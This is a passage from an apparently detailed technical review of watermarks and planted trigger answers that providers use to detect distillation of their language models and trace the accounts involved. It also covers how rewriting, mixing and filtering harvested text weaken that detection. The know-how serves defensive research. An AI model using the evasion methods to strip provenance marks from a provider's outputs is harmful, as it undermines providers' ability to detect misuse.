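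Detection also depends on what the auditor asks the student. When the student had learned from marked English text, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² in four other languages. The student's training also affects detection. A tenfold higher learning rate nearly doubled the exponent of the p-value, while fine-tuning only small add-on matrices cut it by two-thirds.

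A positive result is evidence that the student trained on this provider's marked text, but it doesn't show how the developer obtained that text. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who used ChatGPT to do their tasks, so a developer could buy what it believes is human writing and still train a model that tests positive. If the provider uses one key for all text, the test also can't show which account the text came from.

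### Reasoning traces and newer watermarks

The 2024 experiments used short chatbot answers, but the distillers of 2026 mostly wanted reasoning. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether watermarks pass to a student model through reasoning traces. Its watermark is a version of the Gumbel scheme that switches at random between two keys, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

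The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the student was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The teacher worked through 5,000 mathematics problems four times, once with each of three watermarks and once without any. All three watermarks had three-token windows. The researchers discarded traces with wrong answers, missing endings or long repetitions, and left out problems that the student could already solve. They then trained a separate student on each remaining set and tested it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems:

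| Mark in the training text | Traces kept | Student's GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | none | 64.5% |
| Gumbel scheme | 1,991 | 78.8% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% |
| Unmarked control | 2,400 | 75.5% |

All three watermarks transferred to the distilled students, and none made the text noticeably worse for training. The differences in accuracy between the students changed when each was trained on the same number of traces, so the watermarks probably did not cause them. The Gumbel scheme left the strongest signal per token, while TextSeal made up for a weaker signal by retaining more training data.

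The test for TextSeal gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁴, or 10⁻¹¹⁰ when it put more weight on positions where the teacher's choice was less predictable. The SynthID-Text result matters to providers because Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

However, the auditor in this experiment had the student's weights and the exact traces used to train it. The result shows that a student can absorb these marks from a couple of thousand solutions, but not that a provider could find them in a rival's model through an API without knowing which replies the rival had kept.

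### Watermark Basins

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, including Tom Sander and Pierre Fernandez, who had also worked on the 2024 test, addressed that harder case in *Watermark Basins* (October 2026). They first studied how watermarked text changes a student's weights. They trained two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with watermarked traces and one with clean traces, and compared how far and in which direction the weights had moved. Most of the movement was common to both, since both students had learned mathematics. Subtracting this shared "task direction" left a small movement that only the watermark could explain.

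They then moved the marked student's weights along each direction and repeated an open-weight test. A small step along the watermark direction destroyed the signal, but the signal survived much larger steps along the task direction. The long, narrow region where it survives is the "basin" of the title. This region was mapped for only one student and one key, so the main evidence for the idea is how well the detector built on it works.

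For a black-box audit, Chang and colleagues estimate how the suspect's answers would change the weights of another model, called the probe. The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor sends the suspect 1,900 prompts from one domain, such as mathematics, and keeps the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens in all.
2. The auditor runs the answers through the probe, a small model with no exposure to the watermark, and computes a gradient. This is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable weight, showing which small changes would make the answers more probable.
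3. The auditor does the same with fresh teacher text generated under the provider's real key and under 999 decoy keys, which the provider has never used for customers.
4. Using answers from 43 ordinary models, the auditor finds the 100 main directions in which such gradients vary and removes them from all the others. These directions reflect the task, the format and ordinary language, which would otherwise hide the differences between keys.
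5. For each key, the auditor measures how closely the remaining part of the suspect's gradient points in the same direction as the teacher's. The auditor then ranks the real key among the decoys.

The p-value follows from the rank:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

For a model that never trained on the marked text, the real key is like any other random key, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the decoys. With 999 decoys, p is 0.005 if four of them score at least as high as the real key, and 0.001, the lowest possible value, if none do. Stronger evidence requires more decoys.

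The main trial covered 24 kinds of student, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues trained 50 students of each kind for each window width, or 1,200 per width, on traces marked with TextSeal. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the shares of distilled models detected were:

| Watermark window | Watermark Basins | 2024 black-box test |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 79% | 29% |
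| Two tokens | 66% | 12% |
| Three tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

The older test relies on individual tokens that follow recurring windows, so it has little evidence when windows are wide and rarely recur. The new test uses the gradient to combine weak evidence from the whole text. It also works better when a distiller sets the teacher's sampling temperature low, which makes the teacher pick its most likely tokens more often. At a temperature of 0.5 and with a one-token window, the new test detected 99 percent of one group of students, and the older test detected 2 percent.

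Part of the gap comes from running the older test without weighting. In a smaller comparison, giving more weight to unpredictable positions raised the older test's detection rate from 28 to 60 percent for a one-token window. For a three-token window the rate stayed at 2 percent, so the lack of weighting doesn't explain the new test's advantage there.

The method worked with other watermarks, including SynthID-Text, for which it detected 78 percent of students at the widest window and the strictest threshold. Results varied more between teachers than between watermarks. At the same window and threshold, it detected every student of a Llama model but only 30 percent of the students of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

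Chang and colleagues attribute most of the misses to students that failed to learn the task, and argue that a distiller can avoid detection only by giving up the capability it wanted. That holds for the weakest students, but there is at least one exception. The base version of Qwen3-8B solved 87 percent of the GSM8K problems after distillation, yet the test detected it only 24 percent of the time at the three-token window, compared with 92 percent for the instruction-tuned version.

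The amount of marked text is a more serious limit. With a three-token window, the test did no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the traces carried the mark, and its detection rate exceeded 90 percent only when three-quarters did, even at a looser false-positive rate of 1 percent. If distillers combine text from several providers, the marked share may be below that level. But the training set had only 1,900 traces, so 10 percent was 190. A laboratory training on millions of replies would have far more marked text at the same share, and the experiment does not separate the effect of share from that of amount.

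The auditor must also test the suspect model on the right subject. With a one-token window and the 0.1 percent threshold, the test detected 96 percent of students trained on one collection of mathematics problems when the auditor used new problems from the same collection. It detected 56 percent with another set of competition problems, 3 percent with GSM8K, and none with programming or general conversation. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out distillation in domains the auditor didn't test, and may not rule it out in the domain tested.

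The false-positive rate is an average over randomly chosen keys. At a nominal rate of 5 percent, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of the outputs from clean models, but the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged about a quarter of them. Some keys would do worse than others by chance in any finite trial, but chance alone would lead the worst key to flag only about half as many. A provider could reduce this risk by testing its key on clean models before using it.

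A large company can afford this test. Preparing 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor, and testing each suspect then takes less than two hours of computing, plus the price of the queries. If the real key ranks first, there is evidence that the suspect trained on marked text from the provider's model in the domain tested. The test requires API access to the suspect but not the distiller's own data. Testing for different keys on different accounts is a separate and harder problem.

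### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

A provider can also strengthen the signal by changing the watermark. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from a green-list mark. Much of its fixed bias goes to waste on improbable tokens, which the teacher seldom writes and a student seldom learns to use. They use a small stand-in for the unknown student, the proxy, to decide where the push will have most effect. Each token's score changes in proportion to

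Δ = q · (g − G),

where q is the proxy's probability for the token, g is 1 if the token is green and 0 if not, and G is the total probability of all green tokens. The formula approximates how much training on that token would increase the student's overall use of green tokens.

Suppose the proxy gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.399 and "sugary" 0.001, and "grey" and "sugary" are green. An ordinary green-list mark would raise both green words' scores by the same amount. With this mark, the push depends on each word's probability and on G, the total probability of the green words, which is 0.4. "Grey" gets a push of 0.24 and "overcast" a push of −0.24, while "sugary" gets only 0.0006. The mark therefore mostly affects words that both models could plausibly use.

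To test a suspect, the auditor measures the share of green tokens among its predictions after n different windows. If half the tokens are green and the observed share is s, the p-value is at most

p = e^(−2n(s − 0.5)²).

The formula shows why faint marks require long audits. Bringing p down to 0.001 takes about 1,400 windows if the student picks green tokens 55 percent of the time, and about 35,000 windows if it picks them 51 percent of the time.

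Xu and colleagues compared their watermark with the ordinary green list on mathematics, conversation and programming. At the same teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the p-value was 0.01 with their watermark and 0.09 with the green list. Their watermark also worked when the student and the proxy came from different model families, and with either open-weight or black-box access. A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for an accusation, since one innocent model in a hundred could produce a value that low. Stronger watermarks gave better evidence but made the teacher perform worse. In one experiment, with settings chosen to give similar accuracy, the teacher solved 52 percent of the problems with their watermark and 47 percent with the green list.

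Few customers would accept such a loss, so the researchers suggest marking only streams of requests that look like distillation. The student then trains on a mixture of marked and unmarked replies. Their mark outperformed the ordinary one in most mixtures, though neither worked when the marked share was very small. The method uses one key for everyone, despite the word "fingerprinting" in the title, so it can show only that a student trained on this teacher's marked replies.

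### Planted answers

All of these tests add up small preferences over thousands of tokens. A query-based watermark instead makes the model give a specific, unusual response to a secret question. The owner later asks a suspect model that question and checks the answer.

Researchers originally planted such triggers in a model's weights, for example by training an image classifier to give a chosen wrong label to any picture with a secret pattern. A stolen copy of the weights file retains this response. A distiller usually fails to copy it, because ordinary queries don't contain the pattern and so the answers include no examples of the response. The classifier may also process the pattern with features it hardly uses for anything else, and then its ordinary answers carry no information about the response. Chang and colleagues note that earlier work on stolen models found that planted marks do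 not always survive, for a similar reason, because they lie outside the normal range of data.

Entangled watermarks, which Hengrui Jia and others proposed in 2020, were an early attempt to solve this problem. The owner trains the classifier to represent trigger images and ordinary images with the same internal features. A student model that learns to imitate the ordinary answers then tends to learn the planted response too.

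With a language model, the provider can put the trigger directly in the text it sends out. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning traces and work a statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10 percent of them. A student that trains on the traces sees the statement many times. The auditor then queries the suspect and looks for the planted association:

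| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 5 and 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% and 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% and 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% and 0% |

For the largest student, a single query was nearly always enough. When all the training text carried a green-list watermark, 20 queries failed to detect it in either Llama student. That result is little evidence about radioactivity, because tests for keyed word choice need far more text. An older method based on replacing words with synonyms detected at least 94 percent of the distilled students with five queries, but it also falsely flagged models that had not been distilled 76 to 80 percent of the time.

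The rewriting did not make the teacher less accurate. Its score on the GSM8K problems rose from 89 to 91 percent, perhaps because the larger rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. The teacher was the same DeepSeek model that Xu and colleagues used as their teacher for mathematics, although they tested it under different conditions.

The reported false alarm rates of zero rest on limited evidence. Each rate comes from 100 trials, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The trials also varied the prompts for a given suspect model instead of sampling many independent models. The method also doesn't provide a calculated p-value, as methods based on keyed word choice do.

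If the trigger and target are arbitrary and secret, a match is hard to explain unless the suspect model learned from text containing them. A match is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on this teacher's traces, but it doesn't show how many traces the developer used. The trigger and target are hard to keep secret because every customer who receives a marked trace can read the statement. Ma and colleagues assume that the distiller does not know what to look for.

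### Marks in behaviour

A provider can also put a watermark in how the model behaves in conversation. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions to make a Llama teacher end its replies with a follow-up question about the user's situation. They trained 63 small student models from three families on various versions of the teacher's text, then gave the students new prompts without the hidden instructions. Another model judged the answers, and its judgments agreed well with human annotators'.

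| Model | Follow-up questions without the mark | Mark in every reply | Mark in about a fifth of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2% | 90.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma student | 0.0% | 80.9% | 15.5% |
| OLMo student | 0.7% | 73.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen student | 1.7% | 41.1% | 16.0% |

When every reply carried the mark, the students asked follow-up questions 88.9, 80.9 and 45.2 percent as often as the teacher. The OLMo student asked them more often than the teacher when only a fifth of the replies carried the mark, and Yang and colleagues could not fully explain this result.

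In another version, the habit was a type of advice instead of a question. The teacher used phrases such as "In practice, this works best when" in about a fifth of its replies. Its students then gave this kind of advice in 7 to 12 percent of their answers, four to eight times as often as students of the unmarked teacher. In a trial with 20 people, the average ratings of marked and unmarked conversations differed by no more than about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

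These results show that distillation passes on a conversational habit, but finding the habit in a model doesn't show that the model learned it from a particular teacher, because no secret key ties follow-up questions to one company. Yang and colleagues chose students with no previous training as assistants, so that any habit the students showed would come from the teacher. A rival's commercial chatbot would already have that training, and might ask follow-up questions because its own developers wanted it to. A provider can calculate how an innocent model would score on a keyed watermark, but to use a habit as evidence, it would need to know how often the rival's model would have asked follow-up questions without training on the teacher's text.

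## Reading account identities out of a distilled model

Radioactivity tests check for a single mark shared by all of the provider's text. To identify an account, the provider has to give accounts different marks and then tell those marks apart in one student model.

### Why the marking assumption fails

Researchers designed collusion-secure codes for copies of one work. Every reviewer's screener of a film contains the same scenes, so colluders who splice a version together must take each scene from one of their copies. A language model's replies to different accounts don't have matching parts like this. If one user asks for a sorting program and another asks for help with geometry, no part of the first reply corresponds to any part of the second.

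Cohen and colleagues restored the marking assumption for copied text by tying each position of the codeword to secret keys. But their proof requires blocks of the original text to survive, and a student model generates new text. The student can retain a key only as a slight bias toward some tokens.

That preference may be missing even at a position where all the accounts had the same symbol. Training rewards the student for predicting its training text as a whole, so a pattern that only a small part of the text supports may not last. The provider may also misread the position. Suppose every account had a 1 there, the student picks tokens from the matching list 55 percent of the time, and the provider has 100 tokens to judge by. About one time in six, chance will make the symbol look like a 0. The marking assumption rules out symbols that none of the accounts had, and fingerprinting codes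 tolerate far fewer wrong symbols than missing ones.

Schemes that put codewords in a model's weights have a related problem. *ZK-Trace* (2026) marks copies of a model that monitors interference with satellite navigation, but if a recipient trains a fresh student, the student's weights may contain no identity codeword. The scheme puts a second mark in the model's internal features, but a student that imitates only the model's outputs doesn't inherit that mark either.

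### One key per account

The simplest design gives every account its own key and tests the student for each key in turn. How well the test detects a key depends mainly on how much of the student's training text came from that key's account.

Take a green-list watermark that favours half of the tokens. Suppose that a student trained entirely on text marked with one key picks favoured tokens 55 percent of the time, an excess of 5 percentage points. If the excess shrinks in proportion to the account's share s of the training text, then after N scored tokens the result lies

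z = 2 × 0.05 × s × √N

standard deviations above what an unmarked model would produce. To keep the chance of naming any innocent account among 100 million below one in a thousand, the provider needs z to be about 6.7.

| Account's share of the training text | Excess of favoured tokens | z after a million tokens | Tokens needed for z = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 points | 100 | 4,500 |
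| 1/10 | 0.5 points | 10 | 450,000 |
| 1/100 | 0.05 points | 1 | 45 million |
| 1/24,000 | 0.0002 points | 0.004 | 2.6 trillion |

The last row shows an average account in a pool of 24,000. Its 2.6 trillion tokens are about 17 times as much text as Anthropic observed in Alibaba's summer campaign, assuming 1,000 tokens per reply. Even an auditor who could pay for that many queries would run out of evidence, because a valid test counts each combination of window and token only once, and a one-token window with a list of 100,000 tokens allows only 10 billion combinations. Wider windows allow more combinations but make the mark fainter. If the provider gave a group of accounts one key, the group's share would be larger. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines whether a provider can find such groups from their queries alone.

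The calculation assumes that the mark fades in proportion to the account's share. The open-weight results of Sander and colleagues are fairly close to proportional at larger shares. Their p-value was about 10⁻¹⁵ (a z score of 7.9) when 10 percent of the training data was marked, and about 10⁻⁶ (a z score of 4.7) when 5 percent was. Strict proportionality would have lowered the second z score to 4.0. But 5 percent is still 1,200 times the share of an average account in the pool, and the rule may not hold at shares that small. Chang and colleagues, using a three-token window, did no better than chance with 10 percent of the data marked, although their training set was small.

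The rest of the training data also affects detection. In the 10 percent experiment, the other 90 percent was unmarked text from a language model. When Sander and colleagues replaced it with text written by people, the p-value fell from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³². They suggest that the human text interfered less with the marked text because it shared fewer word sequences with it. A distiller's pool is probably the least favourable mixture, because the text around one account's replies comes from the same teacher and carries other accounts' keys.

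The trace in a student is at least specific to one key, so Chang and colleagues can compare the real key with decoys. A provider could use the same method to rank the keys of suspected accounts. At the speed they report, preparing 24,000 keys would take about 10,800 hours on one graphics processor, which is affordable. The obstacle is that each key's trace would be fainter than in their trials, where all the marked text carried the same key.

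### Testing with the account's own replies

Some traces fade more slowly than others. The student may have learned a particular sentence from one account's reply, and training on the other accounts' text may barely weaken that trace. A provider that kept the reply can test the student on that sentence.

This is why Sander and colleagues could detect the mark so clearly when they had the student's training text, even though only 1 percent of it was marked. That 1 percent was about 1,000 replies, not many more than the roughly 670 that an average account received in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. But the student had trained three times on 100,000 replies in total. Those campaigns collected 16 million, and a student that trains only once on each reply among so many may retain much less of it.

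A provider that has the replies and the student's weights may not need a watermark. In a membership inference test, the auditor checks whether a model predicts certain texts better than similar texts it has never seen. If the replies were not used for training, their scores should have the same distribution as those of fresh text. Sander and colleagues tried this with 5,000 unmarked replies that a student had been trained on, mixed with varying numbers of replies that it had not. The test gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ as long as more than 2 percent of the mixture had been used in training.

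Such a test, run on one account at a time, would identify accounts by the text they received instead of by a hidden code. It would work only for accounts whose text the provider has kept, and this form of membership inference needs open weights. Two accounts that sent nearly the same prompts might also be hard to tell apart, because the teacher would have given them similar replies.

### Shared keys and the average codeword

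The provider can give each account a codeword built from shared keys instead of a key of its own. The scheme of Cohen and colleagues does this, but it suits copied text better than distillation because each block of text carries only one position of the codeword. With 5,400 positions, the keys for any one position mark about one block in 5,400, so each key's trace in the student would be extremely faint even if only one account had supplied the text.

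A better arrangement for distillation is to have the preceding words determine the position in the codeword, as many multi-bit watermarks do. The account's symbol at that position, +1 or −1, then determines which half of the token list the software favours. After training, the student's preference at each position reflects all the accounts that supplied text. If accounts with a +1 supplied 60 percent of the text and accounts with a −1 supplied 40 percent, the average is +0.2, a fifth of the full preference. The student therefore holds something like an average of the accounts' codewords, whereas a pirated film has one symbol in each scene.

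The provider can still compare each account's codeword with that average. At each position it multiplies the account's symbol by the student's average, then adds up the results. Suppose accounts A, B and C supplied equal amounts of text and account D supplied none:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2.00 |
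| B | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2.67 |
| C | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2.67 |
| Average in the student | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +1 | −1 | −0.33 | |
| D (innocent) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.00 |

A, B and C score higher because each contributed to the average. Each account's small contribution adds up over a long code.

Geneticists found the same effect in 2008, when Homer and colleagues showed that published averages could reveal who had taken part in a medical study. The averages gave only the frequency of each genetic variant among the patients, but with enough variants, an investigator who had one person's DNA could tell whether that person was one of the patients. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then restricted access to such data. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, extended the result to averages that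 contain errors and showed that tracing codes and the genetic attack are special cases of one phenomenon.

Their test subtracts the score of a random reference codeword from the suspect's score and compares the difference with a threshold. An innocent account's codeword is independent of the student, so its score should differ from the reference only by chance. This protection does not depend on the marking assumption or on how accurately the student reflects the average. If the student has lost most of the code, guilty accounts are harder to find, but the risk of accusing an innocent one does not increase.

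### Why noisy readings need long codes

How long the code must be depends on how accurately the provider can read the average. Let c accounts supply equal amounts of text, and let their codewords of length m consist of fair coin flips. Each account's own symbol makes up 1/c of the average at every position, so its score gains m/c in total. The other accounts' symbols agree or disagree with it at random, which adds noise of about √(m/c). If each reading also has a random error of size σ, on a scale where a unanimous position reads +1 or −1, that adds further noise of σ√m. For the average colluder to stand out by 6.7 standard deviations, the code needs about

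m = 45 (c + σ²c²)

positions.

| Colluding accounts | Positions with perfect readings | With an error of 0.1 | With an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 450,000 |
| 24,000 | 1.1 million | 260 million | 26 billion |

With perfect readings, the code length grows only as c, because averaging reveals far more than a pirated copy with one symbol per position. With a fixed reading error, the length grows as c², as in Tardos's code. Dwork and colleagues report the same pattern. Ignoring logarithmic factors, exact averages require a length of order c, averages with a constant error require c², and an error of α, if it is at least 1/√c, requires α²c². Their theorems also cover systematic errors, while the formula above assumes independent random ones.

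For 24,000 accounts, the second term dominates once the reading error exceeds about 0.0065. To get smaller errors, a provider has to score more tokens at every position. With the same 5-point preference as before, an error of 1 requires 100 tokens per position and an error of 0.1 requires 10,000. Multiplying by the code lengths in the table gives 2.6 trillion tokens in both cases, the same as with one key per account. The totals match because an account's codeword and the shared key together determine which tokens the software favours for that account, just as a separate key would. Shared keys give the provider fewer keys to manage, but they don't strengthen a faint trace.

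The average account also received too little text to cover the whole codeword. It received 670,000 tokens, but the codeword needs 1.1 million positions even if every reading is perfect.

When a distiller trains on all the text it collected, the provider should be able to identify more of the accounts involved than a studio could when pirates combine copies of a film. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the result depends only on the average, the tracer can identify every member of the group, whereas ordinary codes guarantee identifying only one. Accounts that supplied equal amounts of text would have similar expected scores, so a provider with enough evidence to identify one of them should be able to identify most of the others.

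The distiller may not cooperate, though. If the codewords were all fair coin flips, a student with no preference at any position would be close to the average for a large group and wouldn't reveal any account. Dwork and colleagues therefore require biases that vary smoothly over a wide range, as they do in Tardos's code. An accurate student must then carry information about the accounts. But their theorem assumes the student is accurate to within a constant, and a student can be useful without reproducing the provider's token preferences at all.

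### Altered answers and several teachers

The experiments closest to account tracing began with image classifiers, models that choose a label for a picture. In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) proposed giving wrong labels for fewer than 0.5 percent of each customer's queries. A student with enough capacity memorises these labels along with the correct ones. The provider registers a list of each customer's wrongly labelled pictures, then sends those pictures to a suspect model and counts how many of the wrong labels it returns.

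The system uses a secret key and the picture to decide whether to alter an answer. It doesn't use the customer's identity, so two customers who send the same picture get the same label, right or wrong. This makes it harder for customers to collude, because they can't find the altered answers by comparing replies or remove them by averaging. Customers' lists of altered answers differ only because their queries differ, so customers who send identical queries have identical marks.

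Memorised answers do not necessarily fade as a statistical preference does, because each one concerns a separate picture. In most of the tests by Szyller and colleagues, students reproduced nearly all of the altered labels under ordinary training. With 256 possible labels and 70 altered answers, the chance that a student would match a little over a fifth of the altered answers by coincidence is below 2⁻⁶⁴.

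At a rate of 0.5 percent, an account would have to send 14,000 queries to receive 70 altered answers. The average account in the February campaigns, with about 670 exchanges, would receive three. With 256 possible labels, all three would match by chance about once in 17 million trials, which is too often for a provider with 100 million accounts. A language model could give altered answers that are harder to match by chance, such as an unusual phrase. But the classifiers trained on the same data many times, and a language model trained only once on each of three odd replies may not memorize them.

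*Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu et al., 2022) looks for several owners' marks in one student. Its method, CosWM, adds a small wave to the probabilities that a classifier gives its customers. A secret key sets the wave's frequency, the label it affects and its direction in the space of possible images. A student trained on these probabilities also learns the wave. An owner with the right key can find it as a peak in the frequency spectrum of the student's answers, but with any other key it looks like noise.

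The CosWM paper trained students on the averaged answers of two, four, six or eight marked teachers and searched for each teacher's mark separately. With four or more teachers, CosWM ranked the guilty students above innocent ones much better than *DAWN* did. The height of each wave is divided by the number of teachers, as in the dilution example. About 100 answers were enough to find the mark of a single teacher, compared with 1,000 when there were eight. The owner can compensate with a stronger wave, which lowers accuracy somewhat, but cannot make the wave 24,000 times stronger.

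The set-up also differs from a pool of accounts because all the teachers answered the same questions, so every training example contained every mark. Accounts send different questions, so each example carries only one account's mark. The marks may be less reliable than the original results suggest. CosWM flagged nine of ten marked teachers but none of the 20 students when *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) reran it with different models and training data.

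### Long payloads in image classifiers

Karim and colleagues also built their own mark, TwinMark, which carries a payload long enough to identify a customer. They write it into both outputs that a classifier service might provide, the full set of scores for the possible labels and the list of internal features that the model computes from a picture. In ten trials with 64-bit payloads, they detected an output's mark in every student that had imitated that output. Students that imitated only one output carried no readable mark from the other.

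Longer payloads came through with more errors:

| Payload | Wrong bits when students imitated features | Wrong bits when students imitated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| 256 bits | 20.2% | 9.8% |
| 1,024 bits | 39.3% | 16.5% |

These figures come from five trials at each length, and the mark was detectable in all of them. An error rate of 39.3 percent over 1,024 bits still leaves clear evidence of the payload. A random payload would agree with the student in about 512 places, while the true one agreed in about 621. The difference is 6.8 standard deviations, roughly the margin a provider needs to pick one payload out of 100 million. A student can therefore inherit enough information to identify a customer if all of its training answers carry that customer's payload.

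The trials didn't include students trained on answers with several different payloads. Giving each customer a separate payload would also take a lot of computation, because Karim and colleagues train the mark into the teacher. When they added the score mark after training, they could detect it in only two of ten students. The method also needs full scores or features, so they excluded services that return only a label or the few most likely labels. A chatbot that returns text reveals even less of its scores.

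### A code in the grades

Some of the distillers in Anthropic's reports used Claude to grade their students' answers, so hardly any of Claude's wording reached the student. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a code in the grades. It uses four features of an answer, each with two acceptable alternatives, such as opening a conclusion with "Therefore" or "So", or solving a programming problem from the top down or the bottom up. The code has four signs, each specifying the preferred alternative for one feature. When an answer is good enough and shows one of the features, the judge adds 5 points out of 100 for the preferred alternative or deducts 5 for the other. Reinforcement learning gradually moves the student towards the preferred alternatives.

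The student generates every answer it trains on, so any habit that appears during training must come from the grades. Across nine combinations of student and judge, marked students chose the preferred alternatives 7.6 to 15.4 percentage points more often than students trained with ordinary grades. The grades still improved the students' work, and the mark barely reduced their accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested for the mark by comparing each suspect model with 100 reference models from the same family that had never trained on the marked grades. All eight marked students scored higher than every reference model, and all 40 control models from other families stayed below the threshold. With 100 reference models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101. A p-value that low is reasonable evidence about one registered code, but a provider that tested 24,000 innocent accounts at this level would expect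 to flag about 240.

Four signs allow only 16 codes, so the method can distinguish at most 16 accounts. Li and colleagues tested whether the trace was specific to one code by scoring the same students' answers against the other 15. Codes that differed from the true code in two signs averaged zero, and the code with all four signs reversed had exactly the opposite score. Both results follow from the way the score adds up the four features, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would separate real customers. Codes that differed in one sign averaged half the true code's score, 3.3 to 4.2 points. The detection thresholds for the true code were 1.15 and 1.5 points, so an innocent account with one of these codes could also be flagged, although each code would have its own threshold. A stronger test would train students on several different codes and check whether each student matched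 its own.

### The missing test with many accounts

There appears to be no published experiment in which many accounts received differently marked text and a language model then trained on the mixture.

Sander and colleagues report the nearest result with a language model in an appendix. They marked a teacher's text with messages of 8, 16 or 32 bits, fine-tuned a student on it, and read the message back from the student's answers. They got more of the bits right when more of the training data carried the mark, and fewer when the message was longer. They suggest the method could identify the user who generated the data. But all the marked text carried the same message, as if it came from one account, and they had access to the student's training text when they read the message.

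*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) shows how several watermark keys interfere with one another inside one language model. The owner trains the model to use up to four keys, each switched on by its own special token at the start of the prompt. The model learns all four, but each signal weakens as the owner adds more. With four keys, the test detects a mark only about half the time at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Detection would be harder in a distilled model, because the distiller has no reason to preserve the marks and no special token separates one account's text from another's.

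A small test with simulated accounts would be practical. If ten accounts each supplied a tenth of the training text under separate keys, then by the dilution example, about 450,000 scored tokens would identify any of them, even at the standard needed for 100 million customers. That is fewer than the 600,000 tokens Sander and colleagues scored in their black-box audits. Repeating the test with 100 accounts would take about 45 million tokens and would show whether the trace shrinks in proportion to an account's share or disappears sooner.

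## What rewriting, filtering and further training do to the mark

A distiller may edit and filter the harvested answers before training, then train the student further or compress it before release. Most of these steps have ordinary purposes, but any of them can weaken a mark. Nearly all published measurements use one mark for the whole teacher, so they show how well a provider could still detect copying, not whether it could identify an account.

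### Rewriting the answers

A watermark in word choice depends on short sequences of tokens. With a three-token window, a token counts as evidence only if it and the three tokens before it are still in place. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 32 percent of these four-token sequences survive. With a one-token window, the sequences are only two tokens long, and about 56 percent survive. Rewriting should therefore damage marks with wide windows more than marks with narrow ones.

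Chang and colleagues measured how much of the mark still reaches a student. They had a Qwen model rewrite the teacher's marked reasoning traces at three strengths, leaving the final answers alone, and trained 20 students on each version. Their gradient-based black-box test then detected these shares of the students, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent:

| Rewriting | One-token window | Two tokens | Three tokens |
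|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| Aggressive | 13% | 15% | 0% |

The test would flag about 5 percent of innocent models, and there were few students, so the result in the last row is close to chance. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, with a three-token window, even mild rewriting cut detection from 85 to 25 percent.

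Students trained on the rewritten traces solved more than 77 percent of the GSM8K problems on average, compared with 68 to 69 percent for students trained on the original traces. This weakens Chang and colleagues' argument that a distiller can avoid detection only by giving up the capability it wanted. However, the distiller does have to pay to run a second model over every trace.

Rewriting also makes the provider's logs less useful. After moderate rewriting, an open-weight test that used the teacher's original traces detected about 54 percent of the students. The same test detected 87 to 100 percent when it used the rewritten traces, but only the distiller has those.

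Marks in behaviour do not depend on exact wording, but the evidence about rewriting them is thinner. Yang and colleagues reworded the users' prompts and left the teacher's answers alone. Although its hidden instructions were the same, the teacher asked fewer follow-up questions in response to the reworded prompts, so its students had fewer examples to learn from:

| Model | Follow-up questions, original prompts | Follow-up questions, reworded prompts | Share of the habit kept |
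|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.9% | 60.4% | 66% |
| Gemma student | 80.9% | 47.9% | 59% |
| OLMo student | 73.6% | about 55% | 74% |
| Qwen student | 41.1% | about 18% | 43% |

Yang and colleagues divide each student's figure by the teacher's 66 percent to isolate the loss in the student. By that measure, the students kept 89, 112 and 65 percent. When only about a fifth of the replies carried the mark, the range was 21 to 81 percent, or roughly 14 to 54 percent of the original habit. The results also varied from run to run. Three Gemma students whose training differed only in random seed asked follow-up questions in 34, 52 and 58 percent of their answers.

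Yang and colleagues did not test rewriting the answers themselves, which could remove the follow-up questions. A code in a judge's grades avoids this problem because the distiller receives only numbers and has no text to rewrite.

### Filtering, mixing and the training run

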